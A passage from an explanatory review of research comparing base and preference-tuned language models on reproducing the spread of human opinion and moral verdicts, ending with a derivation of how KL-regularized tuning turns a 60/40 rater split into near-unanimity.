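|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → chat version | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → chat version | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → tuned version | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
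| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

Shuffling the probabilities made every model less like the American public, so their original placement carried some information about opinion. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the spread of the probabilities explains some of the similarity between models and people, and that content may also explain some.

The figures suggest that the base models were closer to Americans' answers because their own answers were less concentrated. Gemma's base version was closer than its tuned version by 0.16, and the gap was still 0.16 after the answers were shuffled. In the other pairs, the gap stayed the same or grew. This comparison is rough, because such distances don't split neatly into a part for spread and a part for content, but nothing in the table suggests that the base models had a better idea of *which* answers Americans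 favour.

The entropy column shows that all the base models' answers were more spread out than Americans' answers, and all the tuned models' answers except Alpaca's were less spread out. (The entropies are comparable only with one another, because the number of answer options varies.) The base models therefore didn't reproduce public disagreement accurately either, and in most pairs tuning replaced too much spread with too little. Only the two tuned Llama 2 models were further from the public's entropy than their base models were.

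If flat answer distributions help base models, they should help most on questions that divide people and not at all where people agree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *SimBench*. They collected 20 datasets of human answers, including answers to the vehicle dilemmas of the Moral Machine experiment, and scored each model on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with people and 0 is a uniform guess. For 13 pairs of models, they subtracted the base model's score from the tuned model's and sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were split.

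Tuning improved predictions by as much as 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and became a loss once the human answers reached a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The public's 60/40 split on assisted dying has an entropy of 0.97, and on questions that divided, a tuned model usually predicts people's answers worse than its base model does.

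From a statistical analysis in the same study, Hu and colleagues estimate that lower entropy reduced the tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while everything else about tuning raised them by 6.5. They attribute that gain mostly to better instruction-following. However, they read base models' answers from the letter probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, the method that had worked much better for GPT-4 in the study by Meister and colleagues. SimBench therefore measures how well each kind of model can predict a population with a method that suits it, not how narrow the tuned models' default answers are.

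### Differences between simulated people

A hundred simulated people can split 60/40 on assisted dying in two ways. Sixty could always say yes and forty always no, or each person could say yes 60 percent of the time. The totals are the same, but the simulated people disagree with one another only in the first case.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, told these cases apart by asking each simulated person the same thing twice. They gave a model 150 different contexts, such as a short description of someone's age, occupation and home town, and asked in each which colour it most associated with a word, for 199 words. The distance between one person's two colours is the internal variability. The average distance between different people's colours is the population variability. Their measure of heterogeneity for a word is

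d = average over people of |internal variability − population variability| / √2

The measure is zero when a person's own two choices are as far apart as the choices of different people. Human participants average 15.8 because their own two choices tend to be closer together than that.

A second task involved comparisons, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues fitted a clustering model to the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among human participants, that probability is 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

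No model matched human variation on colours, and only a few did on comparisons. Preference-tuned models were generally less varied than their counterparts without preference tuning, except for Gemma at the higher temperatures. In a regression, preference tuning lowered the colour measure by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. Both effects were statistically significant, though the first is small compared with the gap between any of these models and people. The models also did not show the extra disagreement about politicians that people show, and Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may have targeted political subjects in their tuning.

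The study comes closer than the survey comparisons to isolating preference tuning, because four of its five pairs compare a preference-tuned model with one that had other fine-tuning. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and its chat version, but the base model gave so many invalid replies that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tasks. Their results therefore concern what preference tuning adds to an already fine-tuned model. The control is still imperfect, because OpenChat, the "non-aligned" model in one pair, had already had some reinforcement learning, and in other pairs the two models were trained separately from the same base. All of the models had 7 billion parameters, and most of the preference-tuned ones had learned from preferences that another AI system supplied.

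Higher temperatures did little to restore variety. Changing the context worked better, but descriptions of a person did less than unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, even when the words in those sentences were scrambled. Such noise makes replies vary without giving the simulated people stable views. Colours and finches are also very different subjects from moral disagreement. The experiment supports the general claim that preference tuning can reduce differences between simulated people, but it does not show how large the effect would be for assisted dying.

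### Predicting what individual people chose

The largest comparison of base and tuned models looks at individual choices rather than survey totals. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions one person received, what they saw and every response they gave. The researchers give a model the transcript up to a response and score its prediction of that response with the loss used in pretraining, so lower scores are better.

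Base models predicted people's behavior better than their tuned versions did in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Binz and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three averages are below 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect, so the finding is notable mainly for its consistency.

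The gap was larger in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Some of this growth may come from the base models, which predicted people better with each generation, so the wider gap does not by itself mean that the tuned models got worse.

Overconfidence could explain a tuned model's higher loss in predicting people's answers, but not a change in accuracy, meaning how often its most likely answer is right. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent on a question about assisted dying, and tuning raises this to 98 percent. If 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, the average loss rises from 0.68 to 1.58 (in natural logarithms), because the tuned model gives "no" a probability of only 2 percent. The most likely answer is still "yes",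 so accuracy stays at 60 percent.

Binz and colleagues measured accuracy this way on the experiments with a fixed set of choices, and the tuned models were also less accurate. Post-training must therefore have sometimes changed which response the models ranked first. Greater determinism can't be the only cause, though it could still account for part of the loss. The gap was widest in reasoning tasks and in experiments on language. The researchers suggest that base models learn people's reasoning shortcuts and systematic errors from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

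*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) makes a similar argument using strategic games. It compared how well base and aligned models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and build reputations, the base model was the better predictor about ten times as often as the aligned one.

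These results bear on moral opinion only indirectly. Psych-201 consists largely of tasks about learning from rewards, taking risks and understanding language. Binz and colleagues added more than 100 studies to an earlier version of the collection, and they classify two of these as moral judgment: the Moral Machine dilemmas and a study of how people judge harmful omissions. The model is also given a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so the test does not measure its default answers.

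Further training can also improve how well a model predicts people. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, even on tasks that were new to it, with an average d of 0.28. Its training rewarded matching what people did, whereas training for an assistant rewards answers that judges or checking programs approve.

### When a base model cannot follow the survey

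A base model is not trained to answer questionnaires, so researchers have to prompt it to use the format. Sorensen and colleagues placed three sample questions with randomly chosen answers before each real question, so that the model would continue with a letter. That letter may have little to do with the question, and changing the sample answers does not remove a preference for the letter "A" itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to favour an option because of its position, but that models of every size still favoured particular letters.

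Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, collected free-text replies instead of answer letters. They wrote each of 59 Pew questions on economic matters as a line in an interview and let the base model continue with the participant's reply, without showing it any answer options. They instructed the tuned models to simulate a participant and sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Another model then matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. They collected 100 replies per question from three pairs of models, once for Americans in general and once for each of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants.

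The base models came closer to the human answers in all 21 comparisons. For the larger Olmo pair, the average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the tuned one. The tuned models' replies were also much more alike in wording than the base models' replies. So the base models' advantage does not depend on measuring opinions by the probabilities that models assign to answer letters.

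But a uniform guess would also have scored 0.27. The base models beat it in only 11 of the 21 comparisons on total variation, but in 20 of 21 on the Wasserstein distance, which means that when they missed, they tended to put the probability on neighbouring answers.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models had learned something about opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the models' replies. In the base models, the pairs that differed most in the survey also tended to differ most in the replies, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.75. A model that merely scattered its answers could not have produced these correlations. The base models shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them and had weaker correlations, between 0.35 and 0.59.

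The tuned models retained what they had learned about public opinion. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages instead of replies, the tuned versions were more accurate than their base versions in two of the three pairs and about equally accurate in the third.

Even this design has weaknesses. Between 13 and 21 percent of the base models' replies were unusable, and the rest may not be a fair sample. The automatic sorter agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of a test set. The base and tuned models were also given different prompts, which is hard to avoid because a format that suits one usually handicaps the other.

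If researchers question the base and tuned models in the same way, comparing the answers can show that post-training has concentrated them. To show that a view people hold has gone missing, researchers also need human answers to the same question, because an even split in the base model's answers may come from trouble with the format.

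## Tuned models compared with human disagreement

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues gave cross-national survey questions to one Anthropic model, which assigned very little probability to some answers that many people had chosen. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, although 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians had chosen it. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67 percent and "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent, although about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians had chosen "morally unacceptable".

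The paper's main results rank countries by their average similarity to the model, so they don't show these gaps. The United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America were closest. A model can be closer to Americans than to anyone else and still almost never give an answer that four in ten Americans give.

When asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model mostly switched from one concentrated answer to another. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer the question about sex, the model put 74 percent of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians had chosen. They also varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which is a separate matter from how concentrated the answers were.

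### Verdicts on real dilemmas

Survey questions are short, but people who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually tell it a story. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses material from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. In one case, a 15-year-old whose mother has died keeps questioning his father about plans to meet friends until his father scolds him for being controlling.

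The original posts would have been a poor test because models train on a great deal of Reddit text and may remember the verdicts. Models also tended to side with the narrator even when more than 90 percent of commenters did not. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each story without the forum's framing, then asked it three times whether the result still looked like a post from the forum. Only 7.2 percent of the 22,451 stories were judged not to look like forum posts all three times. The bias toward the narrator largely disappeared in the retold versions. These stories make up the final Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma.

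Russo and colleagues asked ten tuned models to judge the behaviour in each dilemma acceptable or unacceptable and to give a reason. They gave each model a dilemma once for every human verdict on it, at temperature 1, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. With two possible answers, the absolute difference between these shares equals the total variation distance. They also scored each dilemma by its consensus, the share of commenters on the larger side, which runs from 0.5 to 1.

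Models matched people well when consensus was above 0.9, and the match worsened steadily as consensus fell. Part of that decline is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 0.05 when people split 95/5 and by 0.45 when they split 55/45. The table compares the published results with two mechanical rules. The figures for the rules assume that consensus is spread evenly within each of the study's five bands, which hold almost equal numbers of dilemmas.

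| | Most divided dilemmas (consensus 0.5–0.6) | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Split exactly 50/50 every time | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's models | 0.34 | about 0.25 |
| All ten models pooled | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Models given human value profiles | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On average, the OpenAI models predicted the split among commenters no better than a coin flip would have. They did better than a coin flip where people agreed and much worse where people disagreed. A model that gave the same verdict in every run would be off by at least 0.40 on the most divided dilemmas, so an average error of 0.34 means the models varied their verdicts on some of them. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models frequently defaulted to one dominant judgment in these cases. The prompt also forced a choice between two verdicts, so the models could not answer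 "it depends", as a chatbot otherwise might.

Giving the model a different persona for each run did not help. The average error was 0.29 with ages and genders sampled from those users had disclosed, and 0.27 with profiles of age, gender and political leaning inferred from each commenter's activity elsewhere on Reddit. Pooling the ten models helped slightly, because their most common verdicts differ on some dilemmas.

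### The values behind the verdicts

People can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A language model trained to identify values in text extracted 3,783 expressions of values, such as concern for a brother's emotional well-being, from these reasons. Software grouped these by meaning, and five people helped reduce the groups to 60 values.

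The models and the commenters shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the commenters'. Commenters wrote relatively more about inclusion, convenience and communication.

The gap between people and models is smaller when measured within single dilemmas. The normalized entropy of the values averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was widest on ambiguous dilemmas. Some of the difference may also come from style. Commenters write in many different styles, while a model asked for a concise explanation tends to repeat its phrasing, and an automatic extractor could count repeated phrasing as repeated values.

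To widen the range, Russo and colleagues built a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They first counted how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales, which gives a set of shares G₀. For each topic t, such as money or family, they then fitted a variant of those shares:

G_t ~ Dirichlet(α · G₀), with α = 10

A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of shares that add up to one, and α controls how closely each set follows G₀. For each run, the researchers used G_t to draw a small profile, typically three weighted values, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone.

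The average error fell from 0.22 for the pooled models to 0.08. The profiles name values, not verdicts, so a model could have kept its usual verdict and defended it in new terms, but the verdicts changed. On the most divided dilemmas, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.05, but flipping a coin would also give an error of 0.05 there. The average over all dilemmas is better evidence, because flipping a coin would give an error of 0.25. Profiles drawn in the same way from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad areas such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so random variation in the prompt can't explain the whole gain.

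On another 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the error fell less, from 0.24 to 0.11. The share of the ten most common values dropped from 81.6 to 51.3 percent, still well above the human figure. The method's effect also appears only over many runs, while a user normally sees one reply. When the researchers merged several profiles into a single rationale, 100 participants rated it as reflecting more perspectives than the ordinary one (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but preferred it only 51.6 percent of the time.

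### Who the human judges were

The people in this comparison are volunteers on one English-language forum. It has more than 22 million members, but Russo and colleagues acknowledge that those who comment are online, comfortable with public argument and probably shaped by the norms of English-speaking Western countries. The distance of 0.34 applies only to these commenters, not to the population of any country. The profiling method has the same limit because it learns its values from them, and making a model resemble them more closely could take it further from people elsewhere.

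Commenters may also influence one another, since they can read earlier replies before they write. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested this possible influence with 135 dilemmas from the same forum. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas twice. Between the two judgments, some participants saw information about the forum's verdicts, while a control group saw none. Participants who saw only how the forum had split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of judgments, compared with 5.3 percent in the control group. They did so more often when more of the forum disagreed with them. If real commenters react in the same way, the recorded verdicts lean toward the early majority, and people judging alone would be more divided than the dataset suggests. However, seeing the split made other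 participants more confident, and the experiment did not observe commenters on the forum itself.

### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

A model could miss a 60/40 split in public opinion because it doesn't represent how the public divides, or because that information doesn't affect its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, starting with cases where the correct distribution is beyond dispute. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and ran the prompt 200 times. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

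Raising the temperature can't repair this. In the 70/30 task, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Sampling at temperature T divides that difference by T, so a 70/30 split requires

14.75 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

which gives a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

The same model could describe the distributions almost perfectly. Over five such tasks, the distribution of its single answers differed from the target by an average total variation of 0.52. When Jang and colleagues asked for the percentages, or for a list of 20 sample answers in one reply, the error was 0.03. The order of the lists was nearly identical from one reply to the next, so the model was writing out a sequence with the right proportions rather than drawing 20 answers at random.

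The researchers then tested opinions, using Pew survey questions with five-point answer scales. They wrote personas specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked each of 20 questions under five personas, 50 times per pairing. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 pairings, and one answer made up more than 90 percent of the runs in 80 of the 100. The average entropy of the answers was 9 percent of the maximum.

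Many people fit each persona's description, and they don't all agree, so a persona's 50 answers to the same question should vary even if one person's might not. Differences between personas didn't make up for the lack of variation within each one. When Jang and colleagues collected one answer from each of 100 personas for 100 questions, the pooled answers differed from the Pew results by an average total variation of 0.46. A single request for the public's percentages, without personas, had an error of 0.22. Modelling the personas on people who had answered each question made no significant difference (0.48).

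Meister and colleagues had already found that stated percentages were more accurate than GPT-4's letter probabilities. The new study adds evidence that ignorance of public opinion doesn't explain the failure. The errors of the stated percentages and the persona answers were almost unrelated across questions, with a correlation of 0.008. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the persona answers.

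Post-training has therefore preserved at least most of what a model learned about how opinion divides. A prompt may be able to recover this information without fine-tuning on survey data, which makes repair easier. This does little for someone who asks the question and reads one reply. A correct percentage also doesn't explain why the minority holds its view, and this experiment did not test whether models can explain it.

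The researchers examined the effect of training using openly available models, including OLMo 2, whose developers release the model from every training stage. On artificial targets like the 70/30 task, OLMo 2's average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 that had continued text prediction on large amounts of code sampled slightly better than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version was far worse, at 0.54. Because OLMo 2's stages came one after another, the figures show where the error grew but not what each stage would do by itself. The base models also received worked examples that the tuned models did not.

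Recent models fail to different degrees. On a 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave the favoured answer in 77 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in 100 percent.

Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the placement of the persona reduced GPT-4o's error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. However, spread that comes from rewording doesn't benefit a user who asks in one fixed way. The variation also moved differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so it was not pure noise. The method helped least on value questions where people's answers varied widely, reducing the error only from 0.50 to 0.45. Those questions are the closest in the study to moral disagreement, although none is a dilemma of the kind people post on Reddit.

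### Rare answers in free text

Entropy and total variation need a fixed list of answers. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured free text without one. They converted each human and model response into a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response fell within a set distance of it. As a benchmark, they used a second group of people equal in size to the model's sample.

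On average, five small open models covered 35 to 47 percent of the human responses, depending on the task, while the second group of people covered about 89 percent. The models mostly covered typical responses, and the gap was largest for unusual ones. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage to roughly half but also produced more responses unlike anything people had written.

The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, list ten unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction, so the study is only an analogy for moral opinion. For the fan fiction, the researchers compared complete model stories with short texts written for a fan community. The results do match the pattern in the Reddit rationales, where the models gave the common values and mostly left out the rare ones. The method could be applied to moral arguments, but a distance measure that captures similar wording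 might not distinguish two arguments that use the same vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions.

### When a concentrated answer is the right one

Giving the same verdict every time can be reasonable. If 95 percent of people think an act was wrong, few would want an adviser to defend it in one reply out of 20. The evidence supports this view where people agree. The models in the Reddit study did best on high-consensus dilemmas, and tuning improved predictions on SimBench questions that people tended to answer the same way.

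Even when models reach the same verdicts as people, their reasons can vary less. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short cases from an existing ethics benchmark and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of them, about as often as the people agreed with one another. For everyday acts that they judged wrong, people and models also chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. This overlap averaged 0.69 between pairs of models and 0.42 between pairs of people. All the human judgments came from a pool of five annotators, and a larger group might have overlapped more or less.

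Models that consistently give one verdict in divided cases need a different defence. A 55/45 split among commenters doesn't show that both verdicts are equally well supported, and an adviser who had weighed the case correctly would be right to give the same one every time. If the models are weighing cases correctly, their verdicts should depend on what happened, regardless of how someone describes it.

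van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Their four models rarely changed their verdicts when the text stayed the same. Over 15 runs per dilemma, GPT-4.1's normalized entropy averaged 0.043, which with five possible verdicts is about 0.10 bits, lower than the invented tuned model's 0.14. The temperature of 0.4 accounts for some of that consistency. The researchers then had another model retell each story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. These retellings changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits such as a different day's weather. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts and found the central conflict intact in all of them.

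People's verdicts also depend on how a story is told, and the study gives no human figure to compare with the 24.3 percent. Some of the changes were small, such as from blaming the other person to blaming nobody. Still, a model can give one verdict almost every time and a different one when the story changes from "I" to "she", so its consistency is poor evidence that it has found the better-supported view. Jang and colleagues found that answers were similarly concentrated even when no answer could be better supported than another. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of runs. In the Reddit experiment, verdicts changed most often on morally ambiguous stories, especially those in which the model had first blamed nobody.

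## Why preference tuning turns a small majority into near-unanimity

Text prediction penalises a model for giving an answer more or less often than its training text does. In preference tuning, a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer gets more reward than one that gives it 60 percent of the time, and only the KL penalty limits the shift towards that answer. The size of the shift therefore depends on the difference in reward relative to the penalty's weight, λ.

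### From 60/40 to 98/2

Suppose 60 percent of raters choose a reply that supports assisted dying and 40 percent choose one that opposes it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this split gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the exact solution of the tuning objective, π₀(y) · exp(r/λ) / Z, dividing the result for "yes" by the result for "no" cancels Z:

π*(yes) / π*(no) = [π₀(yes) / π₀(no)] × exp(ln 1.5 / λ) = [π₀(yes) / π₀(no)] × 1.5^(1/λ)

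Tuning multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. The table shows the result for a model that starts at 50/50 and for one that starts at 90% no.

| λ | Multiplier, 1.5^(1/λ) | Yes / no from a 50/50 start | Yes / no from a 10/90 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 / 40 | 14 / 86 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69 / 31 | 20 / 80 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98 / 2 | 86.5 / 13.5 |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97 / 0.03 | 99.7 / 0.3 |

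The invented tuned model's 98/2 split assumes λ = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. These values raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, an 80/20 split at λ = 0.1 becomes 99.9999 percent for the majority. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at λ = 0.1 and 98/2 at λ = 0.01.

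The KL penalty is too weak to prevent near-unanimity when its weight, λ, is low. Moving from a 50/50 split to complete unanimity raises the average reward by half the gap, or 0.20. The KL divergence between a unanimous model and an evenly split one is ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69 at λ = 1 but only 0.07 at λ = 0.1. At the lower weight, the gain in reward is about three times the penalty. The optimum is just short of 100 percent because the penalty rises ever more steeply as the last "no" answers disappear.

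DPO gives the same result without a reward model. When 60 percent of raters prefer "yes", its loss is lowest where σ(λ × the change in log-odds) = 0.6. At that point, the log-odds of "yes" have risen by ln 1.5 / λ. With λ = 0.1, this again multiplies the odds by 57.7. In both methods, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. The figures above use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41.

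### A property of the objective

More data or a better training algorithm would not solve this problem. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show that, under common settings, a model trained to the exact optimum would still put most of its probability on a single region of high-reward answers, whichever algorithm the developer used. For example, suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 0.1. If the weight on the KL penalty, λ, is 0.001, a value they call commonly used, the better answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Some researchers had expected that reversing the direction of the KL divergence would spread probability more widely, but it doesn't reliably prevent the concentration.

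Answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of λ. If raters were split exactly 50/50 on assisted dying and the starting model answered yes nine times in ten, perfect tuning would leave it at 90/10. Preference tuning therefore does not tend to restore a view that an earlier stage made rare, unless raters prefer that view.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but it defines collapse as an answer's probability reaching zero. At λ = 0.05, the invented model still answers no 0.03 percent of the time, and someone who asked it 100 times would have a 97 percent chance of never seeing that answer.

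Removing the KL penalty would reduce variety further. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if one answer has the highest reward, a model trained on reward alone earns the most by giving only that answer, even when the rewards capture human preferences perfectly. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, because a single weight, λ, sets both how closely the model follows its starting distribution and how strongly the objective rewards variety. A developer who lowers λ so that the model can learn from raters also weakens the reward for variety. Several modified objectives use separate weights to avoid this.

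### When the starting model is already one-sided

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper attributes this mainly to a lopsided starting model, not a small λ. At λ = 1, tuning reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model is evenly divided. Suppose instead that the starting model outputs "yes" 99 times in 100, and that 60 percent of raters prefer "no". Even with a perfect reward model, the tuned odds of "yes" are 99 × (40/60), or 66 to 1, so the tuned model still outputs "yes" more than 98 percent of the time, although most raters prefer "no".

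A small λ lets the raters' majority view prevail, while a large λ preserves the opinions the model expressed before tuning. Either setting can eliminate a minority view, and the two effects reinforce each other when the raters and the starting model lean the same way.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies to the same prompt. The starting model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length as a possible cause, since a longer reply is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

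If length is the cause, the experiment provides little evidence about moral opinion. A model can give one text a million times the probability of another and still be evenly divided on assisted dying, because its probability of supporting legalisation is the total probability of all the texts that support it. To measure whether a starting model's views are lopsided, researchers need to group its replies by stance.

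### Where real training departs from the calculation

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the two answers differ only in stance, but neither is true in practice. Training misses the optimum because developers stop it early and because no real model can represent every possible distribution.

Stopping early can preserve variety, but imperfect training can also reduce it further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. As λ shrinks, the ideal result keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions. But if the model can't represent that distribution, training with a small λ favours whichever attainable distribution produces the fewest invalid answers, which may be very narrow. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

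Another source of narrowing is the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied training that maximises average reward in small steps. They showed that the ratio between two answers changes at a rate that depends on each answer's current probability:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model gives a good argument for assisted dying 50 percent of the time, an equally good argument against it 30 percent of the time and an incoherent reply 20 percent of the time. The two good answers earn a reward of 1 and the incoherent one earns 0, so the average is 0.8 and each good answer has a = 0.2. Multiplying a by each answer's probability p gives 0.10 for the argument in favor and 0.06 for the argument against, so the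 more common view gains on the other even though both earn the same reward.

This drift occurs only when some worse answer is present, and it slows as the worse answer disappears. A KL penalty also counteracts it. The drift matters most in long training runs without a penalty, such as many of those on tasks whose answers can be checked.

The assumption that replies differ only in stance matters more for moral questions. Real replies also differ in length, tone and quality of reasoning, and tuning amplifies every difference the reward model picks up. If raters choose the better-written reply, and both sides of the debate are equally well written, the stances will earn nearly equal rewards. A 50.5/49.5 split becomes only 55/45 at λ = 0.1, but 88/12 at λ = 0.01. But a general preference for short replies could make a view rare because it takes longer to explain.

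Some amplification is useful. A 60/40 split can mean that people hold different values, or that they agree but 40 percent of the ratings are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37 percent between raters in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and note that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Where disagreement is noise, amplifying the majority removes errors, much as a majority vote would. But the reward formula does not distinguish between the two cases, so a developer who strengthens the model's preference against clumsy replies also makes its position on assisted dying more one-sided.

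### What pooling does to minorities

A reward model gives each reply one score, although people would disagree about the score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The clearest example is the rater's identity, which is missing because developers combine many raters' data anonymously.

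In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most customers slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

Suppose that leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to each of the 80 percent of customers with high incomes, and that including it is worth 10 points to each of the other 20 percent. Including it has the higher average value, at 2 points compared with 0.8. But each comparison records only which reply a person chose, not how much it mattered to them, so the pooled data show an 80/20 preference for leaving the grant out. At λ = 0.1, tuning turns that 80 percent into 99.9999 percent, which nearly eliminates the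 answer that the minority needed.

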